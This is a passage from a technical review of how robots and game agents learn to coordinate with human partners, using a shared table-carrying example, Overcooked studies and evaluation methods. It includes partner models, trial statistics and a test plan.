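A cloned partner may also follow the robot more readily than a real one would. Because both recorded carriers always took the same route, a clone of person 1 learns to keep moving towards whichever side the table has started to move, even if the robot pulled it there. A robot that practises with this clone can pull towards route A immediately and never clash with it, but a real partner who wants route B might refuse to follow.

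In the earlier waiting example, a clash caused an 8-second delay, and waiting one second gave the robot a cue that was right 80% of the time. Suppose a share $r$ of partners refuse to change their route. Pulling towards route A straight away then causes an average delay of 8 × 0.4$r$ = 3.2$r$ seconds, while waiting for a cue causes an average delay of 1 + 8 × 0.2$r$ = 1 + 1.6$r$ seconds. Waiting is better only if more than 62.5% of partners refuse. If all the training partners give way, reinforcement learning will favour a robot that never waits, regardless of how real people behave.

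Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) write in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that reinforcement learning rewards an agent for exploiting the human model's errors, which the agent can do by leading the model into situations that pairs of people never get into. They also argue that clones perform badly because they have to learn the whole task from a few recordings. Their human model therefore starts as a network trained by self-play in many kitchens, and it only has to learn from the recordings how people differ from a near-optimal player.

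They tested this with simulated humans. Agents trained with the improved human models did best. Agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents, the opposite of what Carroll and colleagues had found. The earlier clones each worked in only one kitchen and used 64 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest onion. The later ones had to work in many kitchens without such features, which probably explains much of the difference. However, a more competent human model is not necessarily more stubborn, so this improvement may not stop a robot from learning to pull.

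Carroll and colleagues suggested training with several human models that together cover the range of human behaviour, even if the individual models are inaccurate. MESH later used a separate proxy human for each strategy. For the table task, the set could include clones that keep to their route.

### Populations of artificial partners

Many recent *Overcooked* agents train with populations of partners built without human recordings. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses 16 self-play partners with different styles and skill levels, some taken from intermediate stages of training. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also uses a varied self-play population. Both test the agent with a partner cloned from human recordings, and the second also tests it with people.

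These populations partly address an objection that Carroll and colleagues raised against their own results. The clone may have helped because its more random behavior exposed the agent to more situations, not because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely but did not rule it out. They also suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both partners and kitchens, then tests with proxy humans in the original five kitchens.

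Other work focuses on generating useful partners. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) generates eight partners per kitchen and examines how well they cover the conventions of human players. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) includes a study in which 40 people each played six rounds with different agents in two complex kitchens. To encourage mutual adaptation, *NestRL* (2026) gives each player access to only some ingredients, so neither can leave all the work to the other.

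A training population can easily include partners who refuse to change their route, but the designer has to decide how many. Recordings of two people don't show how often people give way to a robot, so the designer needs recordings of people with the robot to find out.

### Recording people's responses to a robot

New recordings can include situations that the trained robot causes. In the earlier swaying example, the recorded pairs corrected small sways before they grew, but the robot amplified them. An operator who takes over from the robot could demonstrate how to recover from a large sway.

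Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *INTERACT*, combined many recordings of people with a smaller set that included a robot. Their model predicts a person's upper-body movements over the next second. Most earlier models predicted these from past movements alone, although people also respond to what the robot does. If a person is equally likely to reach for either of two objects, a robot using such a model may conclude that neither is safe to take. The new model therefore also receives the robot's planned hand position $a_R$:

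$$P_\theta(z_H \mid \phi,\, a_R)$$

Here $z_H$ is the person's future movement and $\phi$ is the past movement of both partners. During training on pairs of people, the second person's future position replaces $a_R$.

The team first trained the model on public motion-capture data, including artificial pairs made from recordings of single people, and on 270 recordings they made of pairs of people in a kitchen. They then fine-tuned it on 217 recordings of a person working beside a robot arm. An operator steered the arm with their own hand while the system recorded the operator's body, so each robot position had a matching human position. An additional loss trained the network to represent the two similarly.

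Including the planned action reduced the prediction error in all three human-robot tasks, and the matching loss reduced it further. A model trained only on the robot recordings did much worse, so the human recordings were useful even though the robot had a different body. Kedia and colleagues tested only prediction and did not use the model to control a robot. The test set was also small, with a tenth of the recordings, or about three for the smallest task.

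A robot also can't safely treat every such prediction as a consequence of its own action. In the table recordings, person 1 took route A every time person 2 did, so

$$P(\text{partner takes A} \mid \text{robot takes A}) = 1$$

But the pairs may have agreed on the route beforehand. If the robot insists on route A and half of the 40% who prefer route B give way, only 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of partners will take route A. A robot that planned with the first, higher figure would pull too readily, like one trained with an obedient clone.

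Some of Kedia and colleagues' recordings are better suited to this question. In the cabinet task, the robot reached for one of two objects and the person responded, so the data show the effect of the robot's choice more directly. In the cart task, either could move first while the other waited, so the robot's recorded action could also be the operator's response to the person.

### Demonstrating beside a frozen policy

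*Sequential asymmetric imitation*, the method in *Robots that Collaborate* (June 2026), puts the learned agent into the recording itself. It trains two robots to handle one object together, so its results do not directly concern human partners. An operator can steer only one robot at a time, which leads to three stages:

1. The operator demonstrates robot A's part 56 times while a cooperative person or a passive support holds the other side. Robot A then learns from these demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
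2. The researchers freeze robot A's policy and let it run. The operator demonstrates robot B's part 80 times beside it. Varying robot A's speed and timing gives the operator occasion to show robot B how to wait and recover.
3. Both learned robots work together, and the operator corrects robot A when coordination starts to fail. Robot A then learns from 24 of these corrected runs along with its original demonstrations.

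In the third stage, the researchers give the corrections extra weight in training. If the operator corrects only the base's movement, the researchers can leave the arm out of the loss so that the correction doesn't overwrite a good arm movement.

The experiment compared the full method with two alternatives, each using 80 demonstrations per robot. In one, each robot learned from separate demonstrations that did not include the other robot. The other alternative used the frozen robot A but left out the corrections. The table gives success rates over 30 trials per task, followed by the share of occasions when a robot correctly slowed down or waited for the other.

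| Task | Success: separate | Success: frozen A | Success: all stages | Waiting: separate | Waiting: frozen A | Waiting: all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a bed throw | 23.3% | 36.7% | 53.3% | 26.7% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Spread a tablecloth | 43.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Collect laundry | 50.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% | 31.7% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Carry a painting | 33.3% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 34.4% | 48.9% | 68.9% |

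The order is the same in every task, but the corrections' effect on success in any single task is uncertain. For the painting, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 30% to 64% without corrections and 39% to 73% with them. Waiting improved more clearly, by about 21 percentage points on average. People scored waiting by hand, and a second scorer agreed with 93.4% of the decisions in a sample.

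In one demonstration, the researchers paused robot B while it was spreading the tablecloth. When robot A had been trained separately, it kept pulling until robot B lost its grip. The corrected robot A slowed down and waited.

The operator spent an average of only 6 to 14 seconds per run making corrections, or about 2.5 to 6 minutes per task in total. The runs themselves took roughly 30 to 45 minutes per task. But the stages have to run in order because each later stage depends on the policies from earlier ones. The corrections also changed robot A after robot B had learned to work with the older version.

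Sequential asymmetric imitation did not always beat sharing information between the robots. When communication worked perfectly, a single diffusion policy for both robots succeeded in 70.0% of the tablecloth trials and 66.7% of the painting trials. With a delay of 100 milliseconds and 10% of messages lost, its success rates fell to 53.3% and 43.3%. Sequential asymmetric imitation needs no messages, which also matters for working with human partners because they don't send any.

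A human partner's behaviour cannot be held fixed, however, and it changes as the person gets used to the robot. The third stage would transfer most directly. Volunteers could carry the table with the robot while an operator takes over whenever it turns too early or pulls too hard. The researchers warn that too many corrections could make a robot wait unnecessarily, so the new data should include cases where it ought to keep moving.

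### Letting the partner push the robot off its plan

No set of corrections can cover every partner. Yang and Mavrogiannis therefore built PROACT, which combines a prediction learned from pairs of people with a controller that yields to force. PROACT learns from Freeman and colleagues' recordings how two carriers usually move an object along a given path. Twenty times a second, it uses the last three seconds of object motion to predict the next second. The robot takes the first predicted velocity as its starting point.

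The controller then adds a velocity $v$ that depends on the force $f$ at the robot's gripper:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + M^{-1}(f_t - D v_t)\,\Delta t, \qquad v^{\text{target}} = v^{\text{predicted}} + v$$

$M$ is a virtual mass and $D$ is virtual damping. If the force stays constant, $v$ settles at $f/D$, so with their horizontal damping of 25 newton-seconds per metre, a steady 15-newton pull adds 0.6 metres per second. If the prediction moves the table towards route A at 0.3 metres per second and the partner pulls the opposite way, towards route B, with that force, the table ends up moving towards route B at 0.3 metres per second.

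If the partner lets go, this correction fades quickly and the robot goes back to following its prediction, which depends on a path from a separate planner. If that path stays on side A, the partner may have to keep pulling all the way past the pillar. The experiment used the same path in every trial, and Yang and Mavrogiannis assumed that the person and robot already shared a goal. PROACT therefore helps with carrying an object along an agreed route, but doesn't choose the route.

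Six members of the authors' research group, none of whom had used the system before, each carried a light storage container around obstacles with the robot 18 times. The 108 trials compared three controllers, all of which yielded to force from the person in the same way. The first did nothing else, the second also followed a hand-designed planner, and the third was PROACT.

| Measure | Yielding only | Hand-designed planner | PROACT |
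|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trials | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Time | 20.1 s | 18.8 s | 17.5 s |
| Average force | 13.4 N | 9.3 N | 8.2 N |
| Interaction work | 115.4 J | 59.2 J | 47.1 J |
| Average acceleration | 0.50 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² |

*Interaction work* adds up the mechanical power that passes through the robot's gripper in either direction. PROACT reduced it by 59.2%, or 68.3 joules, compared with yielding alone. A hand-designed planner that used no human data saved 56.2 of those joules, so most of the reduction came from having any plan at all. Learning from human pairs reduced the remaining work by another 20.4%, and results varied considerably between participants.

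The higher acceleration may partly reflect faster turns, but the robot's soft suction gripper could also have caused oscillations, which the prediction then reinforced. Yang and Mavrogiannis saw such oscillations before the grip failed in the two unsuccessful trials. They did not ask the participants how working with the robot felt, and low force alone doesn't show this, because a partner who gives in to the robot also exerts little force.

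### Learning to carry without recorded pairs

Recording human pairs may not be worth the effort if a planner that uses no human data provides most of the benefit. Two teams have trained humanoids to help people carry objects without using any recordings of human pairs.

In *COLA*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a Unitree G1 to help carry an object. A support body held the other end and moved at random speeds, turns and heights. The robot earned rewards for keeping up, keeping the object level and exerting little horizontal force. A first policy had access to the object's exact motion. A second policy learned to imitate the first using only joint and orientation sensors, which are available on the real robot. Training took 48 hours in total on one graphics card.

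The robot learned to infer its partner's movement from small differences between its joints' actual positions and the targets set by its controller. In simulation, the average horizontal force was 14.6 newtons for the version that follows its partner and 12.3 newtons for one that also receives a movement command, compared with about 19 newtons for two alternative designs. The paper gives the reduction in human effort as 24.7% in one place and 31.47% in another. Du and colleagues also tested the real robot carrying boxes, a stretcher and other objects. Another 23 people, who watched videos but didn't carry anything with the robot, rated it 3.96 out of 5 for both smoothness and height tracking, higher than two comparison policies.

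The support body in COLA follows the simulator's commands even if the robot is struggling. In *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a second learning robot as the training partner, so each carrier had to adapt to the other. Their system, C2C, first chooses a clear path for the object. The learned policy then adjusts the robot's speed, posture and wrists twice a second. At deployment, a person replaces the second robot, and motion capture supplies the same measurements the policy received from its simulated partner.

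Across nine simulated tasks, policies trained with an adaptive partner succeeded in an average of 77.1% to 82.1% of trials, compared with 56.5% for a policy trained with a scripted partner. The learning algorithms also differed between the two approaches, so the partner may not account for the whole difference. With a real person, the best policy trained with an adaptive partner succeeded in all five trials in confined spaces and four of five with a very long object, while the policy trained with a scripted partner succeeded in two of five on each task. These results are encouraging, but each policy had only five trials per task.

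Training in simulation avoids several problems with recorded demonstrations. The robot learns with its own body, so nobody has to convert human movements to fit it. It can practise recovering from its own mistakes thousands of times without hurting anyone. It also has no conflicting demonstrations to average. Researchers can add stronger, slower or less predictable partners by changing a few settings.

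But the robot doesn't learn from the reward what people mean by their movements. Suppose a carrier pulls lightly on the table, with 10 newtons of force, to suggest route B. In Du and colleagues' force test, COLA began to follow a pull only above 15 newtons, and smaller forces affected only how it kept its balance. C2C's policy receives the partner's position and whether each hand is in contact, but not the strength of the pull, so the suggestion would change its input only once something moved. PROACT would respond to the pull, since it ignores only forces below 5 newtons, but it would yield to it as a push rather than treat it as a proposal to change the planned route.

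The three systems also choose routes differently:

| System | Training partner or data | What determines the route |
|---|---|---|
| PROACT | Recordings of human pairs | A path from a separate planner |
| COLA | Support body with random movements | The partner's force, or a command to the robot |
| C2C | Second learning robot | Normally the shortest safe path that a vision-language model proposes |

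COLA's following version could go around either side of the pillar if its partner pulled firmly, but it would not help a partner who waits for it to choose. C2C uses a vision-language model to propose paths that make progress, keep clear of obstacles and turn smoothly, then takes the shortest one that passes a collision check. It does not try to find out which side the partner prefers. If it chose route A, it would start on the wrong route for 40% of partners, unless they gave way. Recordings of human pairs would show how many prefer each side and which early movements reveal that preference.

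Self-play agents in *Overcooked* show that partners who learn together can develop habits that people find hard to work with. C2C could have the same problem, although two people holding an object get constant physical feedback that *Overcooked* players do not. None of these studies compares a carrying policy trained with recorded pairs to one trained with simulated partners on the same robot and task.

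A developer could also combine the approaches by having COLA's support body replay movements from recorded pairs instead of random ones. This would add realistic pauses and turns with little extra work, but the replayed partner still wouldn't react to the robot. A cloned partner would react, but it might give way too easily, so the developer would have to add some partners that resist and use carries with real people to decide what proportion should do so.

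## Testing the agent with unfamiliar partners

Having the robot carry objects with real people is the only direct test of whether it works with them, but this is slow, and a badly trained robot could hurt someone. Developers therefore start with faster, safer tests that replace the person with something simpler.

| Test | Stand-in for the partner | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
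|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on held-out pairs | None, only recorded observations | The policy predicts what strangers did | Where the robot's own actions lead |
| Own partner model | Human half of the co-policy | The two halves share a plan that works | Whether anyone else shares it |
| Replay | Recorded person | The robot copes with real movements | How the person would have reacted |
| Proxy human | Clone of people outside the training data | The robot copes with a partner who reacts | People the clone does not resemble |
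| Real people | New volunteers | The robot works with these people | Rare partners and habits that form over weeks |

### Prediction error on held-out pairs

Splitting recordings at random into training and test sets overstates how well a network predicts the routes of new pairs. In the table data, 36 of the 40 training pairs took the same route both times. Suppose a developer holds back 16 of the 80 recordings at random for testing. For each of these, there is a 64/79, or 81%, chance that the same pair's other carry is in the training data. A network that can identify the pair, perhaps by their heights, can copy the route from that other carry and be right 90% of the time. For the remaining recordings, it can predict route A and be right 60% of the time. Overall, it would be about 84% accurate without having learned anything about how partners signal, but its accuracy would fall to 60% with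 a new pair.

Splitting by pair removes this shortcut. In the table protocol, where people change partners, the split must be by group. The developer can train on three of the four training groups, check the result on the fourth, and rotate which group is held out. The fifth group is for a single final test.

Average prediction error is a poor measure of coordination, even with a proper split. If a carry takes 100 time steps and the route is in doubt for five of them, a policy that ignores the partner's pull has a loss of 0.67 nats at each of those five steps, while one that uses the pull has a loss of about 0.32. Averaged over the whole carry, the difference is less than 0.02 nats per step, and the policy that ignores the pull could make that up by predicting walking speed slightly better. The error while the route is in doubt should therefore be reported separately.

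### The agent with its own partner model

A co-policy can play both the human and the agent in simulation. If it fails there, it will probably fail with people too, but success is only weak evidence that it will work with them. One method compared with Co-GAIL almost never failed with its own human model but failed in most tests with replayed human actions.

*Cross-play* is a harder test that pairs separately trained copies with each other. Suppose a developer trains the same co-policy five times, and three copies settle on route A and two on route B. Each copy's robot half succeeds every time with its own human half. When robot halves are paired with human halves from other copies, the routes match in only 8 of the 20 combinations.

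*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a similar effect in a game where two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions could handle new positions with a familiar partner. But with an unfamiliar partner, they earned about half as much as agents that had trained with a varied population of partners.

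Cross-play tests the agent only with other agents. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) designed a study to find out whether cross-play predicts results with people. In their version of the game *Lunar Lander*, one partner controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. They tested each type of agent with 50 simulated partners it had not trained with, and plan to compare the resulting rankings with those from games with human players.

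### Why replays can penalise a good response

Replays of recorded demonstrations contain real human movements, including hesitations that a partner model may have smoothed away. However, a replay cannot adapt when the agent does something different but reasonable.

Suppose person 1 led in half of the recorded carries and followed in the other half. A robot takes over from person 2. It follows every clear lead, and takes route A if the partner waits for it to choose. Live partners who wait would follow it, so it could succeed in every carry. In a replay, the recorded follower still goes wherever the original person 2 went, which was route B 40% of the time. The robot's score is then

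$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

and it loses 20 percentage points for choices that no live follower would have minded. A developer can reduce this problem by replaying only the carries that person 1 led, or by ending the replay when the robot first makes a different but safe choice.

Carrying an object poses a difficulty that handovers don't, because the simulator has to replay either the person's movements or their forces. If it replays the movements, the partner is infinitely strong and the robot cannot shift the table. If it replays the forces, the partner keeps pushing in the recorded direction even after the table has drifted towards the pillar.

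### Proxy humans cover only part of human play

A proxy human reacts to the robot, so it can follow the robot's lead or get in its way. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) checked how well the *Overcooked* clones from Carroll and colleagues' study represented real players. For each game, they calculated one player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered. Human players ranged from doing nearly all of a job to leaving it to their partner. The clones covered only a narrow part of that range in the three kitchens compared.

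The gap affected which agent looked best. Yu and colleagues compared their agent, HSP, with an older agent, MEP. Half of HSP's training partners had private preferences, such as liking one ingredient, while MEP's partners varied but all pursued the official score. The table gives average scores in the Counter Circuit kitchen, where one soup is worth 20 points.

| Partner | MEP | HSP |
|---|---|---|
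| Cloned human | 110 | 107 |
| Script that keeps putting onions on counters | 89 | 108 |
| Script that keeps putting dishes on counters | 53 | 79 |
| Real people | 136 | 157 |

HSP had no advantage when paired with the clones, but it delivered about one more soup per game when paired with people. It also did better with the scripted partners, so testing with them identified the better agent in this case, even though the scripts are crude. Only about 12 people played in each kitchen, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

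Tests with clones can also identify the agent that does best with real people. In the 2026 study of partner and environment diversity, the same agent had the highest average score with clones and with 73 real people. The test clones were trained on only three to five games per kitchen, so each clone is based on the play of at most ten people.

Before using a proxy for the table, a developer can check it against held-out recordings, comparing how often it takes each route, how long it pauses and how often it moves first. A clone that never takes route B would fail this check. Clones may also give way too easily, so the developer also needs scripted partners that insist on their route.

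### Testing specified situations

Average scores can miss rare failures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for unusual inputs. Their early trials with people were too noisy to compare agents without a very large sample.

One set of tests covered ten kinds of situation in *Overcooked* and specified the correct response to each. Some tests changed the kitchen, for example by leaving a finished soup on a counter. In others, the partner blocked a dispenser or tried to get past the agent. The hardest tests required memory, such as noticing that a partner had stopped playing and taking over their jobs. Each situation had several starting positions, because irrelevant details can change what a learned agent does.

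None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-designed planner passed between 75% and 95%, depending on the category, which suggests that the tests were reasonable. When training games started from situations in recordings of human pairs, agents passed more tests, but their average score with held-out partners stayed the same or fell.

The 65% figure is for agents from 2021 and is weak evidence about current ones, but the method still applies to the table. It works best when the right response is obvious. Knott and colleagues discarded ambiguous situations and suggested that later tests could accept any of several reasonable actions. One such ambiguous situation is a partner stopping in front of the pillar. The robot may take either route if the partner is ready to follow, but should stay still if the partner is adjusting their grip.

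A developer can also hold the situation constant and vary the partner. The 2026 diversity study recorded its agents' actions in the same kitchen states with partners of different skill. In one state, an agent put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, and otherwise walked to a fuller pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. For the table, the developer could compare the robot's movements one metre from the pillar after a pull to the left with those after a pull to the right. If they are the same, the robot is not responding to the pull.

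### Recent tests with real people

Most 2025 and 2026 evaluations with human partners still take place in video games. In the diversity study, each person played one short game with each of six agents, in random order. The researchers drew every agent from eight separately trained copies, so a single lucky training run could not determine the result. People rated the new agent as more adaptive and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less.

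In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played with four agents, including a cloned agent, which Carroll and colleagues' user study did not include. Half of the participants preferred the CooT agent, which adjusts its behaviour based on earlier play with the same partner, and many noticed that it improved as they played. The one-minute games in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) leave little time for such improvement.

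Higher team scores don't always come with higher ratings from the human partners. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people played four-minute rounds with TALENTS and two other agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents, but the reported advantage in fluency and trust was over only one of them.

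An agent's speed can also distort a comparison. TALENTS limited how often its agents could act, to match human players. Yu and colleagues made their agents wait seven steps before each action, because people had felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could contribute little to the score.

Physical tests tend to involve fewer people. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 people used speech and pointing to help a robot find hidden objects. The robot succeeded in 96% of 75 trials. Its decision policy caused 15.2% of its unsuitable responses, and most of them came from perception errors or the person's mistakes. A carrying study should likewise record whether the robot misread a pull or read it correctly but responded badly.

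The same study compared each person's first three trials with their later ones. Success and the number of turns did not change significantly, although the system's accuracy may have. This comparison matters for the table because a person who has learned to push the robot towards route B can make the robot look more adaptive than it is.

### What to report

A robot's average success rate depends on which partners it was tested with. Suppose one robot succeeds with 95% of partners who prefer route A and 45% of those who prefer route B, and another succeeds with 75% of each. If 60% of partners prefer route A, both robots average 75%. If 80% do, the first robot's average rises to 85% and the second's stays at 75%. If a paper reports a separate rate for each strategy, readers can calculate the average for their own mix of partners.

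Yu and colleagues' results show that an average score can hide large differences between partners. In one kitchen, onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, and a soup that mixes the two earns no points. With people who cooked onions, all four agents scored between 325 and 344 points. With a scripted partner that used only tomatoes, the three older agents scored between 16 and 23, while HSP scored 278.

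For the table, a report should include at least these measures:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Success | Carries that reach the far side without a collision, for each strategy and each partner |
| Settling time | Seconds from the partner's first cue until both stay on one route, and the share of carries in which this never happens |
| Recovery | Seconds from the partner's change of mind until both stay on the new route |
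| Premature actions | Starts while the partner is visibly not ready, per minute of waiting |
| Collisions | Contacts with the pillar or the partner, and their peak force |
| Effort | Force and interaction work at the partner's end, and how often the partner gave way |
| Ratings | Adaptation, consistency, frustration and trust, after each robot |

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) offers a simple recovery test, in which one simulated partner replaces another halfway through the game. In a test with a live partner, the experimenter can privately signal the person to change routes. The results should include both the average time the robot takes to adapt and the share of trials in which it never does. The average leaves out those failures, so a robot that adapts quickly to easy partners and never to difficult ones will have an excellent average.

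The worst partner's result is important, but it can be low by chance. Suppose a robot has an 80% chance of success with everyone, and 20 people each carry the table with it four times. The chance that at least one person has two or more failures is about 98%, so a worst result of 50% or lower is almost certain even though the robot works equally well with everyone. The developer can invite the people with the lowest scores back for new trials. If their scores stay low, the problem probably lies in how the robot works with them.

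### How many trials and how many people

Even a result that looks clear can be very uncertain. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible success rates after $n$ independent trials with an observed rate of $\hat p$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z = 1.96$. With 14 successes in 20 trials, $\hat p = 0.7$ and the formula gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%. The robot might succeed in only about half of its carries or in more than four out of five.

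Smaller tests leave even more uncertainty. In the C2C carrying tests, which also appear in *Cognition to Control* (2026), one policy succeeded in all five trials of a task and another in two of five. The confidence intervals for their success rates overlap, at 57% to 100% and 12% to 77%.

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated carries with the same person are not independent. In the handover test by Wang and colleagues, the four people had success rates of 55%, 90%, 65% and 25% with MA-InfoGAIL, over 20 trials each. Treating these as 80 independent trials with 47 successes gives an interval of 48% to 69%, which excludes the rates of two of the four people. If each person's rate is treated as one observation, the interval runs from about 16% to the maximum of 100%, because four people are too few to estimate precisely how much partners differ.

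Recruiting more people is therefore usually better than adding trials with the same ones, as it is when recording pairs. A few repeated carries per person still help measure how people adapt and distinguish a difficult partner from bad luck.

### A test plan for the table

The following plan tests two versions of the robot. One infers the partner's route, and the other keeps its starting belief and always takes route A. They are otherwise identical.

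1. Measure prediction error by rotating through the four training groups, with a separate figure for the branch. Run the final version once on the fifth group, which contains 20 carries by five people.
2. Test each robot in simulation with its own partner model, with models from other training runs, and with replays of carries that person 1 led. Then use clones and scripted partners who insist on A, insist on B, switch or wait. Fix any dangerous behaviour before involving people.
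3. Recruit 40 people who took no part in the recordings. Use a light table and a padded pillar, and have an operator ready to stop the robot. Set a limit on force in advance.
4. Let each person do one free carry with each robot, without mentioning routes. Alternate which robot comes first. These carries show the natural mix of preferences and must precede any instructions.
5. Give each person an earpiece and have them do six more carries with each robot, in random order, using the instructions below. Keep the robots' identities hidden.
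6. After the last carry with each robot, collect the ratings. Compare early and late carries to see whether people learned to manage the robot.

| Partner's private instruction | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Take route A and insist on it | Follow to A |
| Take route B and insist on it | Follow to B |
| Start towards one route, then switch on a signal while there is still room to turn | Change route with the partner |
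| Hold the table with both hands, wait, and follow the robot | Start slowly within an agreed time, on either route |
| Take one hand off the table and adjust a glove | Stay still until the hand is back |
| Carry the table as you like | Any route that both can follow safely |

Half of the switchers should start towards A and half towards B. The test should include both kinds of waiting because a robot that always starts after ten seconds would pass one and fail the other.

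Each person does 14 carries of about two minutes each, including the walk back, so a session takes about half an hour. Each instruction provides 40 carries per robot, all with different people. If 34 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 71% to 93%. If a robot never starts early in its 40 glove carries, its true rate of early starts could still be as high as about 9%, so a robot for everyday use would need much longer waiting tests.

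Every person works with both robots, so the developer can count the people with whom only one robot succeeded. The robot that always takes route A should succeed with A-partners and willing followers, and fail with most B-partners. If it also succeeds with B-partners, they are probably giving way despite their instructions, and the developer cannot tell from these carries whether inferring the route helps.
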